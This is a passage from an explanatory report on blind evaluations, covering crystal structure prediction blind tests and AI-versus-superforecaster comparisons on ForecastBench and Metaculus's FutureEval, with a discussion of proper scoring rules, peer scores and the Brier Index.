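Laboratories often can't grow a crystal large enough for the usual X-ray measurement. They can still pass X-rays through a powder of tiny crystals, but this gives a single curve of peaks, from which the structure is much harder to work out. The organisers used Target XXIX to test whether prediction could help. They simulated a powder curve from the known structure, added noise, broadened the peaks and supplied the curve only as a picture, as a chemist might find it in an old patent. Entrants submitted ten candidate structures in order of likelihood.

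Of the 19 teams, only Neumann's submitted the right structure, and it ranked that structure first. The molecule is simple, but the crystal contains three independent copies of it. Searching for such packings takes so much computing that most groups don't attempt it, and only seven groups submitted any packings of this kind.

XtalPi's team produced a structure that matched the real one except that every sixth layer of molecules was upside down. Neumann's team had found both versions and calculated that their energies differed by at most 0.1 kilojoules per mole. No current method could reliably distinguish them by energy, but their powder curves differ slightly. The exercise therefore showed that it is possible to determine a structure by combining a poor measurement with a prediction when neither is enough alone, although most entrants could not yet do this.

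### Mixtures and disorder

For target XXX, the organisers also asked in what proportions the two compounds would crystallise, and said that two of three possible ratios were known to occur. Seven of the 13 groups named the right pair, but this was weak evidence of skill. Random guessing among the three possible pairs would have produced about four correct answers, and two of the seven groups had guessed from the number of places where each molecule can form hydrogen bonds. Finding the packings themselves was a much stricter test, and only two groups found both.

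The test also produced the first blind predictions of disorder. In a disordered crystal, part of the molecule is in different positions in different copies of the molecule, or moves between positions. For the 2:1 mixture in target XXX, Neumann's team submitted two structures and correctly identified them as two versions within one disordered crystal. For target XXVII, a team led by Sarah Price at University College London simulated the crystal at 300 kelvin (about room temperature) and predicted that bulky groups at the molecule's ends would move. The laboratory reported disorder in those groups only after the deadline.

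The organisers hadn't asked for predictions of disorder or told entrants to expect it. That makes the two successes more impressive, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody recorded how often the other groups considered disorder and wrongly ruled it out. A future test could ask every group to predict whether each target was disordered.

### What separate scores for generation and ranking reveal

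If organisers score only a group's first choice, they can't tell whether the group failed because it never generated the right structure or because it ranked that structure too low. The seventh test had clear examples of both problems.

The main difficulty with the antibiotic salt was finding the structure of its more stable form, Form B. Only four of 14 groups generated it. When the organisers supplied it in a list of 500 structures, seven of the eight groups that used quantum-mechanical calculations on the whole crystal ranked it first.

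For the agricultural chemical, by contrast, ranking the structures was harder than generating them. Nine of 17 groups generated Form B, which is the more stable form at room temperature, but only two of 20 put it first in a list of 100. Most of the quantum-mechanical methods placed Forms A and B within 3 kilojoules per mole of each other, which is about the size of the methods' error. Groups would need more accurate energies that include the effect of temperature, and a better search would not help much. Including temperature moved Form B into first place for one of the two successful groups.

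The ranking scores probably overstate how well the methods work. A group normally has to rank all the structures it has generated, and a list of 500 leaves out most of the structures that would compete with the correct one. Entrants also pointed out that short lists suited slow, accurate methods and gave them no reason to use fast ones. For target XXVII, the list did not contain the correct structure, because a fault in the CCDC's matching software had led the organisers to include a close variant instead. They therefore scored that target on the packing of the molecule's rigid core.

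Organisers can also assess generation without knowing the answer, by checking whether different searches find the same structures. After the third test, the entrant Bouke van Eijck compared submissions for two small molecules and found that most methods had produced structures that the others had missed. In the seventh test, Neumann's and XtalPi's teams agreed much better. On average, about three quarters of one team's 100 best structures appeared in the other's full list. But the two teams used similar methods, so they could have missed the same structures.

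### From rigid molecules to drug candidates

The first test, in 1998 and 1999, used two small rigid molecules and one with 28 atoms and two rotatable bonds. In the second, in 2001, several groups predicted the crystal structures of the small molecules, but nobody predicted that of a larger molecule with a part that could rotate freely. In the third, entrants again mostly failed on flexible molecules.

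The breakthrough came in the fourth test, when Neumann and two colleagues predicted all four targets with their first choices. They used quantum-mechanical calculations on whole crystals, which required a great deal of computing, while most others used simpler formulas for the forces between atoms. Other groups then began using the approach. The fifth test included a large, flexible molecule like those in drug development, and success in predicting its structure led the biggest pharmaceutical companies to adopt these methods.

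The sixth test, which ended in 2015, had five targets, including a hydrated salt and a former drug candidate with five known polymorphs. CCDC's *CSP Blind Tests* reports that entrants predicted every structure except one polymorph of the drug candidate.

Results from different tests in the series are not directly comparable, because the targets became harder and the definition of success changed. Entrants could submit three structures per target in the first five tests, a list of 100 in the sixth and a list of 1,500 in the seventh. A method that found the right structure but ranked it 900th would have failed in 2001 and succeeded in 2021. To measure progress properly, organisers would have to run an old method on the new targets, as CASP did with plain versions of AlphaFold.

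### When the laboratory's answer is incomplete

Seven targets, one of them no longer blind, are too few to tell most of the entrants apart. Even with more targets, the laboratory may not have found a target's most stable crystal.

With the antibiotic salt, for example, the laboratory first grew crystals of Form A. When it repeated the experiment it got Form B, and every later attempt to make Form A failed. Chemists call a form like A a disappearing polymorph. If the laboratory had stopped after its first success, the organisers would have had only Form A as the answer and marked down the groups that correctly ranked Form B above it.

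Something similar may still be true of the drug candidate. Its laboratory reported eight solvent-free polymorphs but could determine the structures of only two. In the ranking phase, no group's method placed either of them within 3 kilojoules per mole of its lowest-energy structure. The quantum-mechanical methods, which did well on other targets, were largely consistent in predicting a more stable structure. They may share an error, or they may be right about a crystal that nobody has grown. Growing such a crystal would settle the question, but failing to grow one would not show that it can't exist.

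Marcus Neumann and Jacco van de Streek estimated in 2018 that for 15 to 45% of drug compounds in late development, laboratories have yet to find the most stable crystal form. Both work for a company that sells crystal structure predictions, so they have an interest in a high figure. But even 15% would mean about one target in a test of seven.

A published structure can also be wrong. The laboratory had worked out a room-temperature structure for Form B of the drug candidate from powder data, and the organisers included it in the ranking list. Every group's calculations moved the atoms away from their positions in that structure. Neumann's team proposed a different structure that fitted the powder data better, and nuclear magnetic resonance measurements later supported it.

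It is safer to score whether entrants found the known forms, and how they ranked those forms by stability, than to count every structure ranked above a known form as an error. Organisers should also keep all the entries so they can rescore them if a new polymorph appears.

### Machine-learned energy models since 2022

Three groups in the ranking phase used machine-learned energy models, which are trained on quantum-mechanical calculations and estimate energies much faster than those calculations do. Their results were mixed. The best came from a team led by Noa Marom and Olexandr Isayev at Carnegie Mellon University, which trained a separate AIMNet model for each target on small clusters of molecules.

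AIMNet ranked the correct core packing of target XXVII first and Form B of the agricultural chemical tenth out of 100. It ranked the antibiotic salt's Form B 20th out of 500, while most of the quantum-mechanical methods ranked it first. It ranked the drug candidate's Form B third, while those methods ranked it 22nd to 76th, but the higher ranking is better only if no more stable form exists. A simpler model from the University of Hyderabad ranked the salt's Form B 470th. Neumann's and XtalPi's teams used machine learning more narrowly, to choose which candidates should get a full quantum-mechanical calculation.

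Researchers have since tried models from a newer version, AIMNet2, on drug, electronic and agricultural compounds, and present them as an efficient alternative to full calculations in routine work. But new results on the seventh test's targets are no longer blind, because the answers are public. CCDC's *Overcoming Pharmaceutical and Other Materials Issues Before They Exist* also announced a database of 171,679 structures from the test, which developers could use as training data.

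Testing a method on targets from past challenges can still be useful if the method stays fixed. After the fourth test, researchers applied the winning quantum-mechanical method to targets from the first three, and it ranked eight of ten known structures as the most stable. This result was convincing mainly because the method had already succeeded in a blind test.

Hunnisett and colleagues think that a large model trained on crystal databases could bring a breakthrough like AlphaFold's, but it would have to predict atomic positions more precisely and predict which polymorph is more stable. Only new unpublished targets can show whether a model has achieved this. It is unclear whether an eighth test is under way. The CCDC listed none on its blind-test page in October 2025, and in February 2026 the latest update on its page *The 7th CSP Blind Test* was the publication of the results in October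 2024.

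## Running a forecasting tournament for AI systems and people

The organisers of a forecasting tournament do not have to keep the answers secret, because nobody knows them yet. Their main difficulty is finding good human forecasters for comparison and getting them to answer the same questions as the AI systems at the same time. ForecastBench gives AI systems hundreds of questions every two weeks, but compares them with expert forecasts from 2024. FutureEval uses fewer questions, and its professional forecasters answer them during the same season as the AI systems.

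### The first superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going. He began collecting economic and political predictions from experts and waiting to see which came true. Tetlock published the results in 2005. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the experts did barely better than random guessing.

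In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a four-year tournament to find out whether anyone could do better. Five research teams estimated probabilities for hundreds of questions like those intelligence analysts face, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The project did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after two years.

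After each year, the project selected roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in small teams. With thousands of entrants, some will reach the top by luck, but as a group the superforecasters kept their lead on the next year's questions. This makes them a demanding baseline for AI. The project also ran randomised trials, in which volunteers who worked in teams did better than those who worked alone.

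### How a ForecastBench round works

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original design, and *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the changes the institute made in 2025.

1. Every night, software adds questions to a bank. Market questions come from four sites where people bet on events or give probabilities for them: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. For dataset questions, the software fills in templates from public data on armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. A language model filters out poor questions.
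2. Every two weeks, the software draws 250 questions of each kind. One dataset question from September 2025 asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. A market question asked whether US health authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.
3. The organisers fix the questions ten days before the deadline, which leaves time for a survey of human forecasters when they run one. AI teams get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, so that nobody can realistically answer them all by hand.
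4. Entrants give a probability for every question. Dataset questions ask about several dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Where an AI system gives no answer, the organisers fill in 50% for a dataset question and the site's crowd forecast for a market question.
5. Every night, the software looks up new outcomes and updates the scores. Market and dataset questions each count for half of the total.

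Some market questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, take years to resolve. Until a question resolves, the original design scores each entry by how close it is to the site's latest crowd forecast. This gives an early result, but an entrant who is right when the crowd is wrong gets a poor score in the meantime.

The institute publishes two main leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard shows how well language models forecast without a scaffold or extra training. The Tournament leaderboard allows any method, including web search and combinations of several models, and its entrants also see the market's forecast, which some models copy. A system appears on the leaderboard after 50 days, because the institute found that estimating performance reliably takes about that long. A preliminary list ranks newer entries on dataset questions alone, usually after about ten days.

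### From a clear human lead to likely parity

In the first comparison, in July 2024, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions given to the AI systems. The superforecasters' median forecast (the middle one when the forecasts are put in order) was clearly more accurate than the best model's. The best models did only about as well as the median member of the public.

By October 2025 the public's median had fallen from second place to 22nd. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

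The Forecasting Research Institute announced the next milestone in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. According to the announcement, the best system came from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and chooses a final probability.

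Superforecasters still ranked first overall, but the gap to Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, the system would fall at least that far behind by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05 to treat a gap as real, so none of these systems was demonstrably worse than the superforecasters. This doesn't show that they were equally good, because a value of 0.14 would be unsurprising even if superforecasters had a modest lead.

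On market questions alone, Cassi's system and an anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI system had done before. AI systems had already caught up on dataset questions in May, but those can largely be answered by looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before, which computers do quickly. Market questions more often need judgement about events with no close precedent.

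Seventeen submissions also ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary list. The institute's own analysis suggests that these early rankings are robust, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that list in March 2026 and only one still was in mid-April.

The institute attached caveats to its July announcement. It last collected superforecasts in 2024, and it says extrapolating from them "grows less reliable over time". Rankings may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

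Harford gives later figures on ForecastBench's index. Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning just over 61. That last figure seems to conflict with the October 2025 finding that models had overtaken the public, probably because that finding came mainly from the Tournament leaderboard, where models could see market forecasts.

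Index values from different dates are not directly comparable. According to *The copier line*, a reanalysis of ForecastBench's market scores, the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months, even though they had made no new forecasts, because the organisers' reference point had moved.

### Good Judgment's objections

The company Good Judgment grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, companies and charities. It would probably lose business if clients came to believe that AI forecasts just as well. The company made three main objections in *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, and the institute's own publications support much of what the company says.

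The most serious objection is that the human baseline has not changed since July 2024. AI systems in 2026 answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Even GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters. Comparing them relied entirely on other models that shared questions with both. Newer systems are further from the 2024 round, which leaves more room for error.

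Human forecasters may also have improved since 2024, because they can now use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy by 24 to 28%. A new round would therefore need a rule on AI help. The round would measure what people add to AI if superforecasters were allowed to use it, and otherwise how well they forecast without it, which many of them no longer do.

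Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating. As the company understands it, the organisers assigned three superforecasters to each question, and about eight answered on average. Good Judgment normally uses at least 16, who discuss the question, criticise one another's reasoning and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Taking the median of several forecasts provides some of the benefit of a group, but not the benefit of discussion. The AI side had fewer restrictions, since a Tournament entrant can combine as many models as it likes. The AI systems' parity in July was therefore with a small panel that did not confer, and a full team of superforecasters would probably have forecast better.

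The third objection is that the questions are unlike the problems clients bring. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data is scarce. ForecastBench's market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. An AI system can forecast either fairly well from sports or climate records. All the questions also had yes-or-no answers, while clients often want a range of possible values. These differences do limit what the benchmark shows, and the institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

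The company is less convincing when it calls the dataset questions "an open-book exercise" for AI developers. Developers now know the templates and data sources, so they can practise on this kind of question, which may raise their scores. But they still can't look up next month's figures, so the outcomes remain blind.

Good Judgment's evidence that people forecast better than AI is thin. It says that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small. It also cites a *Financial Times* backtest of decisions on US interest rates, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, so the superforecasters had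 a squared error of 0, but a forecast of 92% would have had an error of only 0.0064. If there had been no cut, the superforecasters would have had the worst possible score.

A new round with superforecasters could settle some of this, and the institute planned one for autumn 2026. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Good Judgment would prefer a different design, in which decision makers propose the questions, forecasters update their answers over time and everyone's forecasts appear on a public dashboard. It warned that repeating the 2024 format would only produce a newer result that would go out of date in turn. In November, after speaking to people at the institute, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. For ForecastBench, he still relied on the July result.

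### How FutureEval compares bots with professionals

Metaculus started its own comparison in 2024 and now calls it FutureEval. The entrants are bots, programs that research a question and submit a forecast without human help. For the human baseline, Metaculus uses its Pro Forecasters, people with strong records on its platform. They are a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the tournament that ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026. Metaculus staff wrote the questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Each answer was yes or no, a number, or one of several outcomes. 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Metaculus ran 62 of these bots itself, and the makers of the others competed for $50,000 in prizes.

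In a separate tournament, ten Pros answered about a third of the questions. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots, because a bot could score well by copying them. Metaculus then dropped questions that it had cancelled, that had problems with their resolution, or that differed between the two tournaments, which left 99 for the comparison.

Metaculus chose the bot team using only the questions that the Pros had not answered. It took the ten bots that did best on those and tested them against the Pros on the other 99. If it had picked the ten best bots on those 99 instead, it would also have picked the luckiest ones, and the team would have looked better than it was.

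Each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts for yes-or-no questions and an average of their probability distributions for numerical questions. Metaculus then calculated a head-to-head score for each question. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

The bots' scores depended on team size. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse, because they included weaker bots. The pattern was the same in summer, when the ten-bot team scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Organisers should therefore choose the team size before they see the scores.

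FutureEval also includes a simpler test of the models themselves. Metaculus runs dozens of its own bots with the same prompt and changes only the model or its news source. In early 2025 one of these basic bots won the tournament. By spring 2026 none made the top ten, although other bot makers could use the same models. Scaffolds now make a visible difference, and *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good one improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

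### Six comparisons between bots and Pros

Metaculus has published six comparisons between the Pros and a bot team. The latest is in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
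| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

The Pros had the better average every season, but in three seasons, including the last two, the interval includes zero. In summer 2026 the Pros led by 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 94% of the time, so that season's result is almost no evidence that the Pros are better forecasters.

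The summer result doesn't prove a tie either. A p-value of 0.935 for an average of −0.26 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the table. Either side could therefore truly be ahead by about six points. That would not be trivial, since Metaculus describes 16 points on a closely related score as roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. To demonstrate a tie, the organisers would have to decide in advance what size of gap is too small to matter, and then include enough questions for the whole interval to fall within that range.

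The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is also too small to be evidence of progress (p = 0.784). The p-value Metaculus published for spring, 0.247, isn't directly comparable with the summer's 0.935, because the spring test was only for a Pro lead and the summer test was for a lead by either side. A two-sided test would give a spring p-value of about 0.49.

The improvement since 2025 is much clearer. The intervals for April–June 2025 and spring 2026 do not overlap, and a Pro lead of 20 points is far outside the summer interval. In July 2026, before Metaculus had published the spring result, Good Judgment wrote that Metaculus's Pros had led "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition. It was describing the first four comparisons.

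The spring average also doesn't show that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the other kinds, but that breakdown included only 21 numerical questions, too few to show a real strength.

Individual rankings favour people more than the team comparison does. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Part of the gap comes from the ranking method, which adds up points over all questions and so penalises a bot that misses some. One bot in the spring tournament, Preseen-Chestnut, averaged 23.16 points per question, close to the fourth-placed Pro's 23.37, but finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because ranking more individuals makes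 it more likely that luck puts one of them in the wrong place.

### Bots in the open Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the platform's most popular tournament for people. Anyone can enter, new questions appear each week, and the current season has $5,000 in prizes. Bots can take part but can't win money.

Metaculus's own basic bots have done respectably. In autumn 2025 one came 23rd of 539 entrants, a rank that overstates its performance because many entrants answer only a few questions. Among the 42 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it was also 23rd, slightly below the middle. In spring 2026 another came 33rd of 1,130, and 33rd of the 54 regular entrants.

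Specialised systems have done much better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes led with about 661 points, while the best human entrant had about 621. Bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in AI forecasters succeeding, but he describes these results as more like those of exhibitions than of strict head-to-head contests.

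That caution is justified because no fixed panel of top forecasters has to answer every question in the Cup, and with hundreds of entrants, the winner has usually been lucky as well as skilful. FutureEval is therefore better evidence on whether AI has caught up with the best people. The Cup mainly shows that the best bots can now compete for first place in a large open field, which the FutureEval team scores could not have shown.

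A bot's record across several tournaments is more convincing than one high finish, just as the superforecasters' second year mattered more than their first. Some bots are starting to build such a record. Preseen's two bots came second and fifth among all the bots in FutureEval's spring tournament, and Preseen came third in the Cup that same season. A bot entered as manticAI came fourth in the spring tournament and was fifth in the summer Cup standings of 20 August. Cassi's bot came sixth in the spring tournament and was fourth in those Cup standings, and Cassi's system led the AI entrants on ForecastBench in July.

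## Choosing a scoring rule

ForecastBench scores forecasts by squared error, FutureEval uses a logarithmic score, and CASP ranks teams by how far they finish above or below the average entrant. The choice of rule can change who wins. It can also change what people submit, because entrants who know the rule can adjust their answers to suit it.

### Rules that reward honest probabilities

Scoring forecasters by the probability they put on whatever happened encourages them to overstate their confidence. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with the roll of a die. The chance of a six is about 17%. A forecaster who says so scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80. Saying 0% would give the highest average score.

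Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be the probability the forecaster believes and *f* the one they report. If the event happens, the squared error is (1 − *f*)². If it doesn't, the error is *f*². The expected score is therefore

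*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero if they report *p* and positive otherwise. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 0.9 gives 0.25, and reporting 1 gives 0.30. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability can't expect to do better than 0.21, which comes from chance alone.

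Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, is not proper. With the same true chance of 0.7, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.7 expects an error of 0.42, while one who claims certainty by reporting 1 expects only 0.30.

A proper rule encourages honesty only among people who want the best expected score. Cash prizes for the top few places can give forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities, as *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) pointed out about Metaculus tournaments of the time.

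Organisers can also spoil a proper scoring rule by how they average scores over time. Metaculus lets people update their forecasts and averages their scores over the life of a question. One of its example questions is whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can close early only if the answer is yes. If the averaging stopped when the question closed early, a forecaster could gain by saying nearly 100% at the start and switching to a low figure near the end. Metaculus prevents this by counting the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zeros, so each day's weight is fixed in advance.

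### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. This rule is also strictly proper. If an event's true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of −0.61 and reporting 0.9 gives −0.76.

It differs from the Brier score mainly in how much a confident error costs:

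| Probability given to an event that didn't happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | minus infinity |

A forecaster who raises a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.009 on the logarithmic score if they are right, but loses 2.3 if they are wrong. On the Brier score, the same change makes them lose less than 0.02 if they are wrong.

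The logarithmic score is better when differences between small probabilities matter. An engineer deciding whether to reinforce a dam needs to know whether the yearly risk of failure is 1% or 0.1%, and the Brier score gives forecasters who disagree about that almost the same score. The Brier score is safer for a short tournament, where one confident wrong answer could outweigh the rest of an entrant's forecasts under the logarithmic score. This is a particular risk with AI systems, which may misread a question or return a badly formatted number.

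Organisers who use a logarithmic scoring rule need to limit extreme forecasts. Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. But limits can have side effects. In the bot tournament of April to June 2025, the software rejected numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's stated range, so bots were not penalised for their worst numerical forecasts, as Metaculus acknowledged.

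For a numerical question, the logarithmic score depends only on how much probability the forecaster put at the true value. *Scoring Rules*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of two people forecasting the number of goals in a football match. Both give the same probability to the actual number, so they get the same score, although one of them also thought some wildly different results were quite likely. That person would do worse on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which takes distance from the true value into account. The CRPS suits questions where a near miss is useful, such as next quarter's sales. The logarithmic score makes more sense where the possible answers have no natural order, such as which of five candidates will win.

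### Scores relative to other entrants

An average Brier score of 0.10 could be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones. Metaculus deals with this by comparing each forecaster with everyone else who answered. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster's peer score is

100 × the average, over all the other forecasters, of (ln *own* − ln *other*)

where *own* and *other* are the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what happened. Suppose three people forecast an event, and it happens.

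| Forecaster | Probability given | Logarithmic score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | −0.223 | +63.4 |
| Ben | 60% | −0.511 | +20.3 |
| Carla | 30% | −1.204 | −83.7 |

Ana beat Ben by 0.288 and Carla by 0.981. The average is 0.634, which gives her 63.4 points. The three peer scores always add up to zero, because whatever one person gains in a comparison, the other loses. The score is still proper, since Ana can't influence what the others report.

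The head-to-head scores in FutureEval use the same calculation with just two entrants, the bot team and the Pro team, which makes them easier to interpret. On 55 yes-or-no questions in April to June 2025, the bot team averaged −14.8. This means it typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 14% lower than the Pros did, for example 60% where the Pros said 70%.

A peer score depends on who else enters. If a fourth person had given the event 5%, Ben's score would have risen from 20 to 96 without any change in his forecast. The combined forecast of Metaculus users averages 12.9 on the main site, which is very good against that field, but a bot that scores 12.9 against other bots may be much weaker. To compare seasons, organisers should calculate scores against a fixed reference, such as a simple bot run unchanged each time.

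### Comparing entrants who answered different questions

Peer scores work well only if entrants have answered mostly the same questions, but on ForecastBench the superforecasters and the newest AI systems have no questions in common. The organisers therefore estimate each question's difficulty and subtract it from every entrant's squared error on that question.

For dataset questions they use a method called two-way fixed effects. It treats each squared error as the sum of a number for the entrant and a number for the question, and finds the values that best fit all the results together. Here is a simplified case with invented Brier scores:

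| Entrant | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | did not answer |
| Older model | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| New system | did not answer | 0.15 |

The older model did 0.05 worse in 2026, so the method treats the 2026 questions as 0.05 harder. Subtracting that 0.05 from the new system's score leaves 0.10. The new system then ties with the superforecasters, even though they had no questions in common.

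The calculation assumes that harder questions raise everyone's error by the same amount. If they raise superforecasters' error by less than a language model's, the adjustment will be wrong for superforecasters. It also assumes that the older model was as good a forecaster in 2026 as in 2024, which is doubtful because its knowledge had gone out of date. If stale knowledge accounted for 0.03 of its extra error, the new questions were only 0.02 harder, and the new system should get 0.13. ForecastBench reduces this problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

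The Tournament leaderboard uses a simpler adjustment for market questions. It subtracts each question's difficulty, defined as the squared error of the market's forecast on the day entries were due, from the entrant's squared error. An entrant who submitted the market's forecast from that day would therefore score zero. *The copier line* recalculated the superforecasters' result from the public data. On 57 resolved market questions, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.

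The same analysis found that an entrant's advantage over the market differs between easy and hard questions. When the market's error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two thirds of a unit. Part of this could be because a surprising outcome most raises the error of whoever was most confident. But a second check, which sorted questions by how certain the market had been instead of by difficulty score, found the same pattern. The average forecaster's result against the market differed by 0.035 between the questions where the market was most certain and those where it was least certain, which is twice the superforecasters' overall lead over the market.

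Apparently this did not badly distort the comparison with AI, though it could have. Among the stronger entrants the difference was only 0.013, and the superforecasters' questions were not concentrated where it would have helped them. Correcting for the mix of questions moved their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour, though this correction covers only market questions.

Even an imperfect adjustment is much better than none. In the Forecasting Research Institute's own simulations, where the true order of the forecasters was known, rankings by adjusted Brier score had a correlation of 0.91 with that order, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. *An IRT forecasting model*, by a team that included Tetlock and Mellers, uses a more flexible method borrowed from the statistics of school exams. It estimates both how hard each question is and how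 sharply it separates good forecasters from poor ones.

### The Brier Index

ForecastBench has published its results on a different scale since March 2026. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The scale runs from 0%, for a forecaster who is always certain and wrong, to 100%, for one who is always certain and right. In April 2026, Good Judgment reported Brier scores on market questions of about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system. The formula converts these to 80.3 and 75.7, which closely match the published index values of 80.3 and 75.8.

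The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who gives a 51% chance to everything that happens and a 49% chance to everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but has an index of 51.

The institute first described the index as strictly proper, then withdrew the claim after two readers spotted the mistake. With a single question, the index is 100% minus the absolute error, so a forecaster would do best by claiming certainty. The problem shrinks quickly with more questions. With ten independent questions that each have a true chance of 70%, the best forecast for each is already very close to 70%, and ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions.

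The software averages the squared errors before it takes the square root, and that order also matters. If one forecaster misses by 0.3 on both of two questions, and another is exactly right on the first but misses by 0.5 on the second, averaging first gives them scores of 70 and 65. Taking the root of each squared error first would give them 70 and 75, wrongly ranking the second forecaster above the first.

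Changing the scale can affect conclusions even if the rankings stay the same. When the institute switched to the index, its estimate of when AI would catch up with superforecasters moved from March to May 2027 without any new evidence. The estimate moved because the institute had drawn a straight line on each scale, and a trend that is straight on one is curved on the other.

Before converting an adjusted market score to the index, the software adds back the average difficulty of all market questions so that the result resembles an ordinary Brier score. This average rose by 37% between April and August 2026, so the superforecasters' published index fell even though their adjusted score stayed the same. Adjusted scores are therefore better for comparing results from two dates.

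### Measuring how close a structure is

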